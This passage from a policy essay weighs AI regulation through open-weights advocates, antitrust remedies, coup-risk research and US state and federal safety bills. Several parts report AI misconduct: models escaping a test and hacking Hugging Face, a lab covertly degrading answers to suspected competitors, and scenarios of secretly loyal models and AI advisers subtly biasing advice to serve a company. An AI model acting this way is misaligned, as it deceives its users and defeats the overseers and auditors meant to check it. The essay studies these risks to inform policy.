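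He doesn't think stricter enforcement would help. People could pool their gaming computers over the internet to train a model, and governments could stop them only by monitoring everyone's personal machines.

Howard would regulate how people use AI instead. Someone who did harm with a model would be liable, but its developer generally would not, unless the developer had been negligent or had clearly contributed to the harm. Companies would have to disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure, and some of those systems would need safety checks and audits in advance. If desktop DNA printers could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, he would secure the printers, which he considers a much smaller job than restricting the world's computers. Experts in security and biology would have full access to the best models to use for defence.

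This argument is strongest against a system that requires permission to develop or release a model. It applies to Anthropic's June 2026 proposal but hardly at all to California's SB 53, which relies on disclosure. Howard himself supports disclosure rules.

Howard's argument is incomplete even against licensing. He gives good reasons to expect that some models would leak, but publishing the weights gives them to every criminal at once, including those who could never have stolen them. Like Zuckerberg's, his conclusion therefore depends on open models helping defenders more than attackers. Training costs have also risen. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in 2026 in the billions of dollars, so far fewer outsiders can train their own. This makes restrictions easier to enforce than Howard expected, but it also makes the gap between insiders and everyone else harder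 to close.

Howard also argues that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face escaped from a test, so a rule that applied only when a company put a model into a product would have applied too late. Howard could reply that running a test counts as use, but regulators would then need authority over what labs do before release, which is close to the regulation of development that he opposes.

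Finally, he thought lawmakers had time to wait, citing a forecast of a less than 1% chance of transformative general AI by 2043. Anyone who expects such AI much sooner has less reason to accept this part of his advice.

Howard has a professional stake in the outcome, because his teaching and research depend on models that people can take apart and modify. In December 2023 he also co-founded Answer.AI, a for-profit research lab.

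### Mozilla and Konwinski

Openness had become a much broader cause by the end of October 2023, when Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models, but said this was also true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight, proprietary control could protect society. They also warned that rushing into "the wrong kind of regulation" could concentrate power and hurt competition.

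More than 1,800 people signed the statement, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral, Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, and Amba Kak, who helps to lead the AI Now Institute, a research group that wants to break up large technology companies. The signatories could agree partly because the statement did not define "the wrong kind of regulation" and acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should release open models. The statement is good evidence that many experts value openness, but a lobbyist can't fairly cite it as opposition to any particular bill.

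Mozilla is more favourable to regulation than the investors are. It said in a submission to a US Senate forum that binding rules should be part of the response to AI. The Mozilla Foundation's *Sign the Petition* calls for enforceable regulation and for policies to prevent monopolies, and rejects self-regulation. But Mozilla (2024) joined the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, in urging the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in deciding whether to regulate the publication of open weights.

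Mozilla is a non-profit foundation that owns a technology company and an AI lab, Mozilla.ai, so it would benefit from rules that favoured open development. Its anti-monopoly policies would also affect Google, which provides most of its revenue by paying to be the default search engine in Firefox.

By 2026 Konwinski worried more about the labs' own decisions than about what regulators might do. Anthropic had made undisclosed changes aimed at users who seemed to be training competing systems, but Konwinski thought the deeper problem was the company's assumption that "the decision was theirs to make". He saw the same assumption in the wider practice of letting a few labs choose who may work at the frontier and what research they may do.

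Konwinski takes the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, and says he does not want openness regardless of the consequences. He argues that safety depends on finding and correcting errors, as it does in medicine and aviation, so more researchers need access to advanced systems. Universities did much of the work behind modern AI but can no longer afford to study the best models. He therefore proposes a research commons, a shared institution with its own computing power and staff, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies. He admits it would never match the largest labs' budgets, but hopes that having fewer resources would lead its staff to ideas the labs had overlooked.

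This plan doesn't require Congress to reject a safety law. A law could have dealt with the Anthropic episode by making labs tell users when they deliberately degrade a model's answers. The commons would also need chips and access to the best models, so it would depend on the companies whose power worries him unless someone made them share.

Konwinski has a large stake himself. He co-founded Databricks, which sells data and AI software, and Perplexity, an AI search company. According to Heath's *The fight to keep AI research in the open* (2026), he is spending $100 million of his own money on the cause through the Laude Institute, which he also co-founded. HumanX's *Andy Konwinski* also lists him as a co-founder of Laude Ventures. A venture investor benefits when researchers can start companies without a big lab's permission, but giving away $100 million suggests he isn't acting only for profit.

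### The anti-monopoly remedies

Mozilla's foundation also funded von Thun and Hanley's *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (2024), a plan for using competition policy to keep AI open. But many anti-monopoly advocates doubt that open models alone can keep the market open, because anyone who runs one still needs chips and data centres.

The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing (renting out computers over the internet), models and applications. All applications depend on the lower layers, though the constant appearance of new ones makes the industry look competitive. When they wrote, estimates of Nvidia's share of the market for AI processors ran from 80% to 95%. On the standard measure of market concentration, an 80% share alone scores 6,400, more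 than three times the level at which US guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud computing, and each also had an interest in models.

A company in that position can squeeze a rival. Suppose a cloud provider charges a start-up $10 for the computing it needs to answer a batch of questions, then sells its own model's answers to the same questions for $9. The start-up loses money on every sale, however good its model is. An antitrust suit would probably fail, because in 2009 the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim by internet providers that bought wholesale connections from AT&T and competed with it for customers. The court held that AT&T had no duty to sell to them, so it had no duty to offer fair terms.

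Narechania and Sitaraman would keep antitrust enforcement and add rules that apply before any abuse takes place. They point out that antitrust cases take years, deal with one company at a time and depend on doctrines that courts have narrowed.

The most drastic of these is structural separation, which prohibits owners of essential infrastructure from competing with the businesses that depend on it. In 1906 Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake, so that they could not favour their own cargo. A similar law for AI would stop cloud companies from developing models. Regulators could enforce it fairly easily, because they would only need to know which businesses a company was in. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* also proposes barring chip designers from investing in AI developers.

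Equal-access rules would let a company stay in both businesses as long as it gave its rivals the same terms as its own divisions. Cloud companies would have to publish uniform prices, and chip companies would have to treat customers equally during shortages. These rules are less disruptive than a break-up but harder to enforce, because a regulator has to find out how a company treated each customer.

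The AI Now Institute wants merger regulators to review partnerships as well as takeovers. A cloud company can gain influence over a start-up without buying it, by investing in it, giving it computing credits or hiring most of its staff. Small purchases can also escape review because they fall below the value at which companies must notify the government. The institute gives Nvidia's purchases of the start-ups Deci and OctoAI as examples.

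Public computing capacity would give developers an alternative to the private cloud. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Corrigan (2025) compares it to the US Postal Service, which operates alongside FedEx and UPS. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the government must own the computers, because merely renting them for researchers would send more money to the dominant companies.

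A public cloud could reduce market concentration but concentrate political power further, since officials would have a new way to decide who could train a model. Another of Narechania and Sitaraman's proposals would reduce this danger by having universities, non-profits and the government own a research cloud as a cooperative, so that no single agency would control it.

Corrigan offers some historical evidence that such intervention can help. AT&T's telephone monopoly paid for Bell Labs, whose inventions led to the semiconductor and the laser. But the company kept some products, including the answering machine, off the market because it feared they would hurt its main business. A 1956 antitrust settlement made AT&T license all of its more than 7,800 patents for free. Economists later found that this raised follow-on innovation outside telecommunications by 15%. The case is good evidence for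 making a dominant company share its technology, but it also shows how monopoly profits can pay for research that smaller firms could not afford. Corrigan accepts that too much competition can reduce innovation, just as too little can.

### Who would bear the remedies

All these remedies except public computing are regulation, and several would apply to companies that signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights. Nvidia would have to treat its customers equally and might have to give up its investments in AI developers. Google could lose either its cloud business or its models. According to the AI Now Institute, Google was preparing in 2025 to argue in an antitrust case that structural separation would harm national security. Meta has built its own model into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and a ban on companies favouring their own products could limit this.

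Venture investors would also lose something, because they often make their money when a large company buys a start-up. But start-ups might gain more from these remedies than from the defeat of a safety bill. Andreessen Horowitz itself says computing is their largest cost. If a start-up spent $6 million a year on computing, a 20% fall in prices would save it $1.2 million. A start-up too small for a safety bill to cover would save nothing on compliance if the bill were defeated.

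Anti-monopoly arguments would also apply to Anthropic. Amazon is one of its investors, and the Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* lists Anthropic with Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI as the powerful corporations leading the change. The AI Now Institute criticised both the companies that fought SB 1047 and Anthropic's hesitant support for it. AI Now also thinks that talk of human extinction has distracted governments from the harm AI companies already do.

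Anti-monopoly advocates share one of the investors' complaints. The *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023), written by the campaign group Accountable Tech with AI Now and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, warns that complex systems of audits tend to strengthen industry leaders and overburden small businesses. Andreessen Horowitz later said much the same about SB 1047. But the three groups concluded that the law should be simpler and stricter. They would go much further than the FRONTIER Act, prohibiting some uses of AI outright and making companies prove before release that their other systems were not harmful. Their model was drug approval, in which about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reaches the market.

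In California, SB 1047 combined the two causes. Its sponsors were two AI safety groups and an economic justice group, Economic Security California Action (2024), which wanted AI developed for the public instead of for "market dominance". According to a California State Senate announcement, the bill would have created a public computing cluster called CalCompute and required cloud companies and frontier developers to publish their prices and avoid price discrimination. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* records opposition to the bill from the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose backers have included Google and Amazon. SB 53 later revived the plan for CalCompute.

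This alliance could weaken if competition makes AI development more dangerous. Accountable Tech argues that separating cloud companies from AI would calm the race, since those companies release unsafe products to dominate the market early. But cheaper computing would let more developers reach the frontier, and each would have a reason to move quickly. Someone who worries mainly about catastrophe might therefore support public computing for safety research but hesitate over a policy that gave every developer cheaper chips.

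Members of each group disagree with one another, so the table names who holds each position.

| Group | Release testing | Liability | Limits on open weights | Antitrust enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms and investors | Anthropic wants mandatory tests and a power to block models; Zuckerberg would share unfinished models with officials but opposes a power to block | Sacks favours product liability; Andreessen Horowitz objected to new civil liability in SB 1047 | Meta opposes them; Anthropic wants the same tests for open and closed models, but no ban | Google resisted structural separation, according to the AI Now Institute |
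| Open-source researchers | Howard opposes licensing models but accepts advance checks on some sensitive uses | Howard would generally hold the misuser liable, not the developer | Howard opposes them; Mozilla urges great caution | The Mozilla Foundation wants policies to prevent monopolies |
| Anti-monopoly advocates | Accountable Tech wants companies to prove before release that systems are not harmful | Accountable Tech wants officials to support people who sue over harm from AI | Corrigan wants public funding for open models | Narechania and Sitaraman, Corrigan and the AI Now Institute want enforcement and new rules set in advance |

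## Safety researchers who fear concentrated power

Every anti-monopoly remedy depends on a government that obeys its own laws. A small group of AI safety researchers worries that someone with advanced AI could seize that government or make it irrelevant without overthrowing it. They share much of the fear behind Zuckerberg's balance-of-power argument, but most of them conclude that the largest labs should face stricter legal limits.

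Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote the most detailed account, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Forethought is a research organisation that studies how societies might cope with very advanced AI. Davidson and Finnveden did most of the work while employed at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes duties that would fall on Anthropic as heavily as on its rivals.

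These researchers consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can also control robots. In 2025 they said such AI was far beyond any existing system but might plausibly arrive within five or ten years. The people best placed to misuse it would be heads of AI companies, heads of state and senior military officers.

### How AI could replace a plotter's accomplices

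A coup may need very few soldiers. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's article for the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives the examples of the sixty troops who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small forces succeed when the rest of the army does not resist. In a mature democracy, most soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their comrades to be loyal too, so a plotter has good reason to expect resistance. Even a successful plotter needs officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going.

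A leader could use AI to replace the people whose cooperation he needs with systems loyal only to him. Suppose a country that fears war buys robots to replace its soldiers. The president, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, but do not specify which takes priority. If he later orders the robots to close the legislature, they may do it. Human soldiers might have refused, and the president could not have been sure they would obey.

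Training the robots to refuse illegal orders would not settle what they should do in a constitutional crisis, when people disagree about what is legal. The robots could defer to a court, but Forethought points out that the judges could then stage a coup themselves. Such a coup would fail today because people would ignore a supreme court that declared itself the government.

A plotter could also hide the loyalty. A lab's chief executive might order the AI systems that do its research to make the next models secretly loyal to him. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and an army would eventually buy one. Today this plot would need skilled people willing to do the work and keep quiet about it, but obedient AI systems would do both. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, though in 2025 the deception was crude and easy to find. Nobody knows whether detection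 will keep up. Even if it does, outside auditors may miss a hidden loyalty because they have weaker AI than the lab or too little access to its training data.

Finally, a few people might be the only ones with access to the most powerful AI. A lab whose models can do AI research might pull far ahead of its competitors. Forethought estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, one company could run 1 billion to 10 billion copies of such a system by 2030. Executives or officials with sole control of that workforce could use it to hack an army's robots, build weapons in secret, or find legal loopholes for dismantling constitutional checks. Raising a private army now takes years and involves thousands of people, any of whom might report it. Automated design and manufacture would remove the delay and the need for those people, and no rival would have comparable AI to respond with.

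These dangers can make each other worse. For instance, an executive with far better AI than the auditors could more easily hide a model's loyalty from them.

The case rests mainly on reasoning about future systems, and Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" without giving a probability. Two of the routes require governments to give AI important jobs. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Zershaaneh Qureshi objected that armies buy new technology slowly. Hadshar replied that the slowness worried her more, because an army with little practice in vetting AI might adopt it suddenly in a crisis. That could happen, but slow procurement would also give legislators time to write rules.

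Exclusive access requires a large lead. By April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on a difficult science test, and Forethought expected rising costs to reduce the number of serious competitors. Kimi K3, which outranked one of Anthropic's models in July 2026, is evidence against that prediction so far. But public rankings cover only released models, and Forethought worries most about those that companies keep for themselves.

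### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI could concentrate power even if nobody plots to seize it. In their account, governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money as workers and taxpayers, and because they can vote or revolt against those in power. If AI did every job better and more cheaply, the first reason would disappear. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would gain no revenue by educating children, and employers would have no reason to offer good wages.

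The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by oil needs enough workers and roads to get the oil to a port, but it can neglect everyone else without losing much income. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect on government budgets. Corporate taxes provided an average of 11.5% of revenue in the rich countries of the OECD in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. A rise in the corporate tax share towards the Saudi figure would be a sign of the curse.

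AI could be worse than oil in two ways. It does not run out, so a government would have less reason to develop other industries. It could also replace the officials and soldiers that even an oil state needs.

The analogy is weaker as a prediction of how governments would behave. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. Yet child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, argue that rulers such as Oman's spent on welfare because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine answer that surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless. Their argument therefore depends on people losing both their economic value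 and their power to threaten a government.

Another of their examples, the Democratic Republic of Congo, is poor evidence that resource income made the government stop caring about its citizens. The country has more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals, although nearly three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. But a government cannot fund itself with minerals that nobody has mined. The World Bank, in the passage they quote, attributes the country's poverty to conflict, instability and authoritarian rule.

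Norway is the best-known exception. It was already a stable democracy with an efficient civil service when it found oil, and it has saved more than $300,000 per person in a national fund. Drago and Laine also cite a study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with relatively strong democracies avoided the damage, which is encouraging for today's democracies. But Hadshar suggested in her 80,000 Hours interview that Norway may have stayed democratic partly because it still needed its taxpayers. It gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, compared with roughly 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway would therefore be a poor guide to what would happen in a country that got nearly all its revenue from AI.

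AI companies would also need buyers for what AI produces. Oil states sell mostly to foreigners, who earn their money elsewhere, but automation would reduce the incomes of many of the AI companies' own customers. Drago and Laine reply that companies could trade with one another and work on projects for governments and the very rich. This is possible in principle, but no modern economy has worked that way.

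### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar helped write the coup report, but she gives more weight than Davidson to slower changes. She thinks extreme concentration would probably come from a mixture of seizures of power, growing wealth, and damage to people's ability to understand what is happening. Each makes the others easier. For example, wealth buys political influence, and people who cannot see what the wealthy are doing cannot organise against it.

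In her picture of a future United States, elections continue but no longer affect the decisions that matter most. The parties choose their candidates with the help of AI systems from a few technology companies, and the systems favour candidates who suit those companies. Most people have no job, so candidates compete to offer the largest payments from the state. Voters grow richer and have little reason to complain. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment, and influences what everyone reads.

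A fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours shows how this could defeat an antitrust case. The US government puts all American AI development under one council to compete with China, and a leading company supplies the council's AI advisers. The president wants to block a merger that would give the company 60% of the country's AI computing power. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would let China overtake America and cause an economic collapse. The models subtly favour the company, but nobody else has AI good enough to find the bias, and the president's proposal fails.

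Qureshi's main objection was that almost nobody wants this future, not even most of today's rich and powerful, who would also lose influence. Hadshar answered that change might be too fast or too confusing for them to organise, and that many of them might give up power in exchange for great wealth. Qureshi also pointed out that democracies already give retired and unemployed people a vote and look after their interests. Hadshar agreed that values matter but did not want to rely on them alone, because people living on state payments have no labour to withhold in a strike.

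Hadshar acknowledges that the information part of her account is the least certain. Qureshi cited research suggesting that most people still get their news from established outlets and are harder to mislead than many fear. Hadshar accepts that AI could make fact-checking cheaper and leave the public better informed. She worries that the powerful would have much better tools than everyone else, and that journalists and judges would come to depend on AI systems whose biases they could not detect.

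### The remedies

These authors propose duties on labs, duties on governments, and wider access to AI. The table sorts their main proposals.

| Type | Proposal | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on labs | Train models to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups or secret loyalties | Forethought |
| Duties on labs | Let independent auditors examine models and training data for secret loyalties | Forethought |
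| Duties on labs | Prevent even senior executives from tampering with models or using unrestricted ones unsupervised | Forethought |
| Duties on labs | Disclose capabilities, safeguards and uses of computing power, including for unreleased models | Forethought |
| Duties on governments | Buy military AI from several developers and divide command over it | Forethought |
| Duties on governments | Forbid the partisan use of government AI | Forethought |
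| Duties on governments | Require DNA suppliers to check their customers, and pay for defences against pandemics and hacking | Drago and Laine |
| Wider access | Give legislators and auditors powerful AI, and the public too where this is safe | Forethought and 80,000 Hours |
| Wider access | Build data centres in democracies outside the United States | 80,000 Hours |
| Wider access | Develop cheap models that people can run themselves and tools that make workers more productive | Drago and Laine |

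Forethought wants governments to impose the duties on labs through purchasing contracts, regulation and legislation, and suggests that regulators could require approval before some dangerous kinds of development or release. Requiring approval is a form of the permission system that Sacks opposes. It also faces Howard's objection that whoever grants the licences could become too powerful. Forethought's answer is to divide the oversight by giving information to the executive, legislators from every major party, expert bodies and many of the lab's employees.

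Dividing oversight makes abuse harder, but Hadshar acknowledges that supervising labs more closely could still make it easier for officials to seize power, even as it prevents a company from doing so. Even an audit for secret loyalties could have this effect. A well-meaning company might have hidden a way to disable its systems if a president misused them, and the auditors would remove it. When Qureshi asked whether companies or governments deserved more trust, Hadshar said there was no robust answer.

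Forethought is especially hopeful about contracts in which a lab limits what a government may do with its AI, because the government cannot rewrite those terms alone. But the government can buy from a competitor with looser terms, so the contracts are a reliable check only if every capable supplier insists on similar limits. Similarly, Hadshar thinks that if a president fills the army with personally loyal AI, part of what has gone wrong is that the companies failed to coordinate against it.

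Drago and Laine rely much less on regulating AI developers to prevent catastrophes. They mainly ask for government-funded projects to build defences, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. They oppose plans to lock down the labs or put AI under one authority, and fear that a disaster would make such plans popular, so they think anyone who cares about liberty should want technology that prevents disasters. Their position is close to Zuckerberg's preference for controlling dangerous materials instead of models.

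Drago has a commercial interest in this approach. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which emphasises privacy in its AI work, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025). The essays recommend that people control their own data and have AI systems aligned to them as individuals, so a company working on private AI could gain if people adopted the idea.

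### What they say about open weights

Forethought's coup report asks who should have each AI capability, and its main text does not mention open weights. Forethought says most capabilities can be public "with negligible risk". It would usually share AI skill in strategy and general office work widely, because one person's monopoly on it would be more dangerous than public use. It says hacking ability should go first to people who protect critical systems. It also wants employees and auditors to have the AI that does AI research, so that nobody can give AI systems loyalties too sophisticated for others to find. Forethought would not share military capabilities widely, but it wants several government bodies to supervise them.

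This plan is easier to follow when a model stays on a company's servers than when its weights are published. The company can give auditors full access, give the public a version that refuses to hack, and keep records of what both do. It loses that control if it publishes the weights. Forethought therefore supports sharing without endorsing the publication of every model's weights.

Drago and Laine endorse open weights, chiefly to keep prices down. They imagine an AI system that can do a skilled job for $20,000 a year. An employer would pay that to replace a worker, but few workers could afford it. A free model of similar quality would force the price down. Drago and Laine accept that spreading AI also helps criminals and terrorists, so they want better defences. They also argue that a world full of capable AI could better resist a rogue system, unless AI improves itself extremely quickly.

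Their plan needs time, and they may have less than they expected. In 2025 the length of software tasks that AI could complete was doubling every seven months. Based on that trend, they estimated that AI would be able to complete month-long tasks in almost seven years. By November 2026 METR, the group that measures this trend, had found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would roughly halve the wait.

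Hadshar's position is between theirs and Forethought's silence on the subject. Her article for 80,000 Hours recommends sharing the best capabilities widely "whenever this is safe", and otherwise with several trusted groups, such as Congress and auditors. She warned in the interview that tools based on open models would not put the public on equal terms with the powerful, because companies or states would own the best models.

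### Why several competing labs would not be enough

These authors all prefer several AI developers to one. Forethought advises governments to avoid a single national project unless they need one to reduce other risks. It acknowledges that a single project might face less pressure to rush and could better protect its models from foreign spies. Drago and Laine oppose a single project more firmly because they do not trust any central authority to give up its power later. Hadshar favours an arrangement like Intelsat, the international organisation that managed a global satellite network. One international body would govern AI development but contract the work to several companies of similar ability.

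How much having several suppliers helps depends on where the threat comes from. Suppose three companies each supply a third of an army's robots. If one company's robots are secretly loyal to its chief executive, the other two-thirds can resist, as long as the companies did not all use the same AI to design their robots. But if the president has required all three companies to make their robots obey him, having three suppliers does not help. Competition may even help him, since a company that refuses could lose the contract to one that agrees.

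The safety researchers disagree with the investors on this point, but they agree that a single unchecked lab would be dangerous. Forethought lists "lobbying for restrictions on competitors" as a way for a leading lab to extend its lead, which is much what Sacks accuses Anthropic of doing. Forethought and Hadshar also share the investors' distrust of a government monopoly. Their distrust goes further than Zuckerberg's, since he would let the US government have exclusive use of the most advanced systems for a time, while Forethought strongly advises against giving any one actor sole access to a dangerous capability.

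But competition among products on sale does not show customers what a lab's unreleased model can do, or stop a chief executive from using it alone. Hadshar therefore thinks antitrust law is useful but insufficient, and wants new limits on AI systems themselves. The state safety laws and the FRONTIER Act impose duties on developers, so even strict versions would leave out much of what Forethought proposes. Rules about who commands military AI, and what a president may order it to do, would need separate legislation.

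## Whether safety bills favour the largest companies

A high coverage threshold spares start-ups the direct cost of a safety law. But the law might still favour the very largest companies over medium-sized ones, or apply to start-ups later as computing gets cheaper.

### Who has to comply

| Measure | Coverage threshold | Main duties | Sanctions | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, or a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million | Safety protocol, yearly outside audit, shutdown capability, incident reports within 72 hours, reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then up to 30% | No exemption, but the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control |
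| SB 53 | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heavier duties begin above $500 million in annual revenue | A public report on each new model and notice of serious incidents; large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Same duties as for closed models |
| RAISE Act, as signed | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties begin above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, oversight by a new state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Same duties as for closed models |
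| FRONTIER Act (pending) | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later substantial modification; duties vary with the developer's size | Published model descriptions, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports | The Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order against a model | The threshold depends on compute, not on how the developer releases the model |

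When California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, no developer had disclosed a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill would have applied first to the next models from the few labs that could spend $100 million on one training run. A year later, the companies most likely to face SB 53's heavier duties were OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. KQED reported that legislators had narrowed that bill to large AI programs about a week before Anthropic endorsed it. This timing counts against the claim that Anthropic wanted a law that burdened start-ups.

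Before signing New York's RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that replaced its training-cost test with California's $500 million revenue threshold. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also say their bill is aimed at the industry's largest companies. One of them, Scott Franklin, described its targets as a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

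These laws could cover more companies later, as Andreessen Horowitz said of SB 1047. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center, gave the same warning about fixed thresholds in general. His warning applies best to a threshold based on computing power alone. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million chip-hours if each chip performs a thousand trillion operations per second. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour, that costs $56 million, and the price of the same run will fall as chips improve.

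SB 1047 would not have covered the $56 million run, because it cost less than $100 million. California officials could have changed the bill's compute threshold from 2027, but the $100 million figure would have changed only with inflation, so cheaper computing alone would not have brought start-ups under the bill's main test. SB 53 has no cost test, so the same run would give its developer some duties even if the company had no revenue. It can therefore reach smaller companies than SB 1047's main test would have, though it requires much less of them.

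A threshold also becomes less accurate as training methods improve. LawAI, a legal research institute, told a California working group that an outdated threshold could miss risky models and still cover older ones that no longer need special treatment. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

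### Fine-tuners and open models

SB 1047 was most likely to affect a start-up through its rule on fine-tuning. At the same rent of $2 per chip-hour, the rule's threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost about $17 million to reach. A well-funded start-up could spend that much adapting a large open model, and if the original model was covered, the start-up would have taken on the full duties of a developer. This supports part of Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about the bill. But ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computing power, so the bill would not have covered most companies that build products on other people's models.

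SB 53 is less clear about fine-tuning. Its compute total includes the original training run and any later modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model becomes a frontier developer itself, because the original run already exceeds 10²⁶ operations. A small company would then have to publish a report and disclose serious incidents. A bank or retailer with more than $500 million in revenue might face the heavier duties, since the test counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI. Regulating a retailer as a frontier lab would be strange, and legislators could prevent it by counting only the computing power a company adds itself.

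How much a safety bill burdens developers of open models depends more on the kind of duty it imposes than on the developer's size. The final text of SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down only the models and modified copies they controlled, which answered much of the objection that nobody could publish weights legally. But it still required a developer to take reasonable care that its model, or someone else's modified version of it, would not help cause a catastrophe. A company that published its weights would have found it harder to show such care, because it could not monitor use or keep its safeguards in place.

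SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely avoid this problem because an open developer can publish a safety framework as easily as a closed one, although the open developer may find it harder to learn about incidents. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would work much better against a closed model than against an open one that people had already downloaded.

### What an exemption changes

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a safety law costs every company it covers $2 million a year, regardless of size. The table gives that cost as a share of revenue, first with no exemption and then with an exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million.

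| Annual revenue | No exemption | Exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | 0% |
| $499 million | 0.4% | 0% |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $50 billion | 0.004% | 0.004% |

Without the exemption, the law's cost as a share of revenue is 2,500 times as high for the start-up as for the large company, which is the situation Andreessen and Sacks describe.

With the exemption, the company at $500 million is in the worst position. The law costs it 100 times as large a share of its revenue as it costs the giant, while a competitor just below the threshold pays nothing. An exemption therefore protects start-ups but does not equalise the burden, relative to revenue, among the companies still covered. If the next serious challenger to the leading labs already has revenue of $600 million, the law still favours the leaders.

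The jump in compliance costs at $500 million in revenue could discourage growth, as Perault argued, but how strongly depends on the size of the jump. A company with $499 million in revenue that keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar as profit would need $10 million more in revenue to pay for $2 million in compliance costs. It would therefore make less money anywhere between $500 million and $509 million than if it had stopped growing. A company growing by 50% a year would pass through that range in about two weeks, so probably few would stop. If compliance cost $20 million, though, the range would extend to $599 million, and the incentive to stop growing would be serious.

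SB 53 reduces the jump in duties at $500 million in revenue by applying some of them to frontier developers below that line. But its maximum fine favours the largest companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the line and 0.002% for one with $50 billion. SB 1047 would have tied fines to the cost of training the model, so a first violation could have cost $10 million for a $100 million training run and $100 million for a $1 billion run. SB 1047's fines would have weighed more heavily on the biggest developers, and industry fought that bill harder than SB 53.

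### Evidence from European privacy law

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to see much effect on the market. Better data exist on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Both sides in the AI dispute can learn from it because it imposed new compliance work on a fast-moving industry with a few dominant companies.

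In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement, before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. A week after it did, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the European Union. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and a measure of concentration among the vendors rose by 17%. Much of the increase came from vendors owned by Google and Facebook, whose relative shares grew.

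This is evidence that a law can increase concentration unintentionally. Websites could face penalties for a vendor's handling of data, so they had a reason to keep the vendors they trusted most, which were often the biggest. The overall rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising, which regulators examined most closely. Looking only at the first week would therefore exaggerate the lasting effect.

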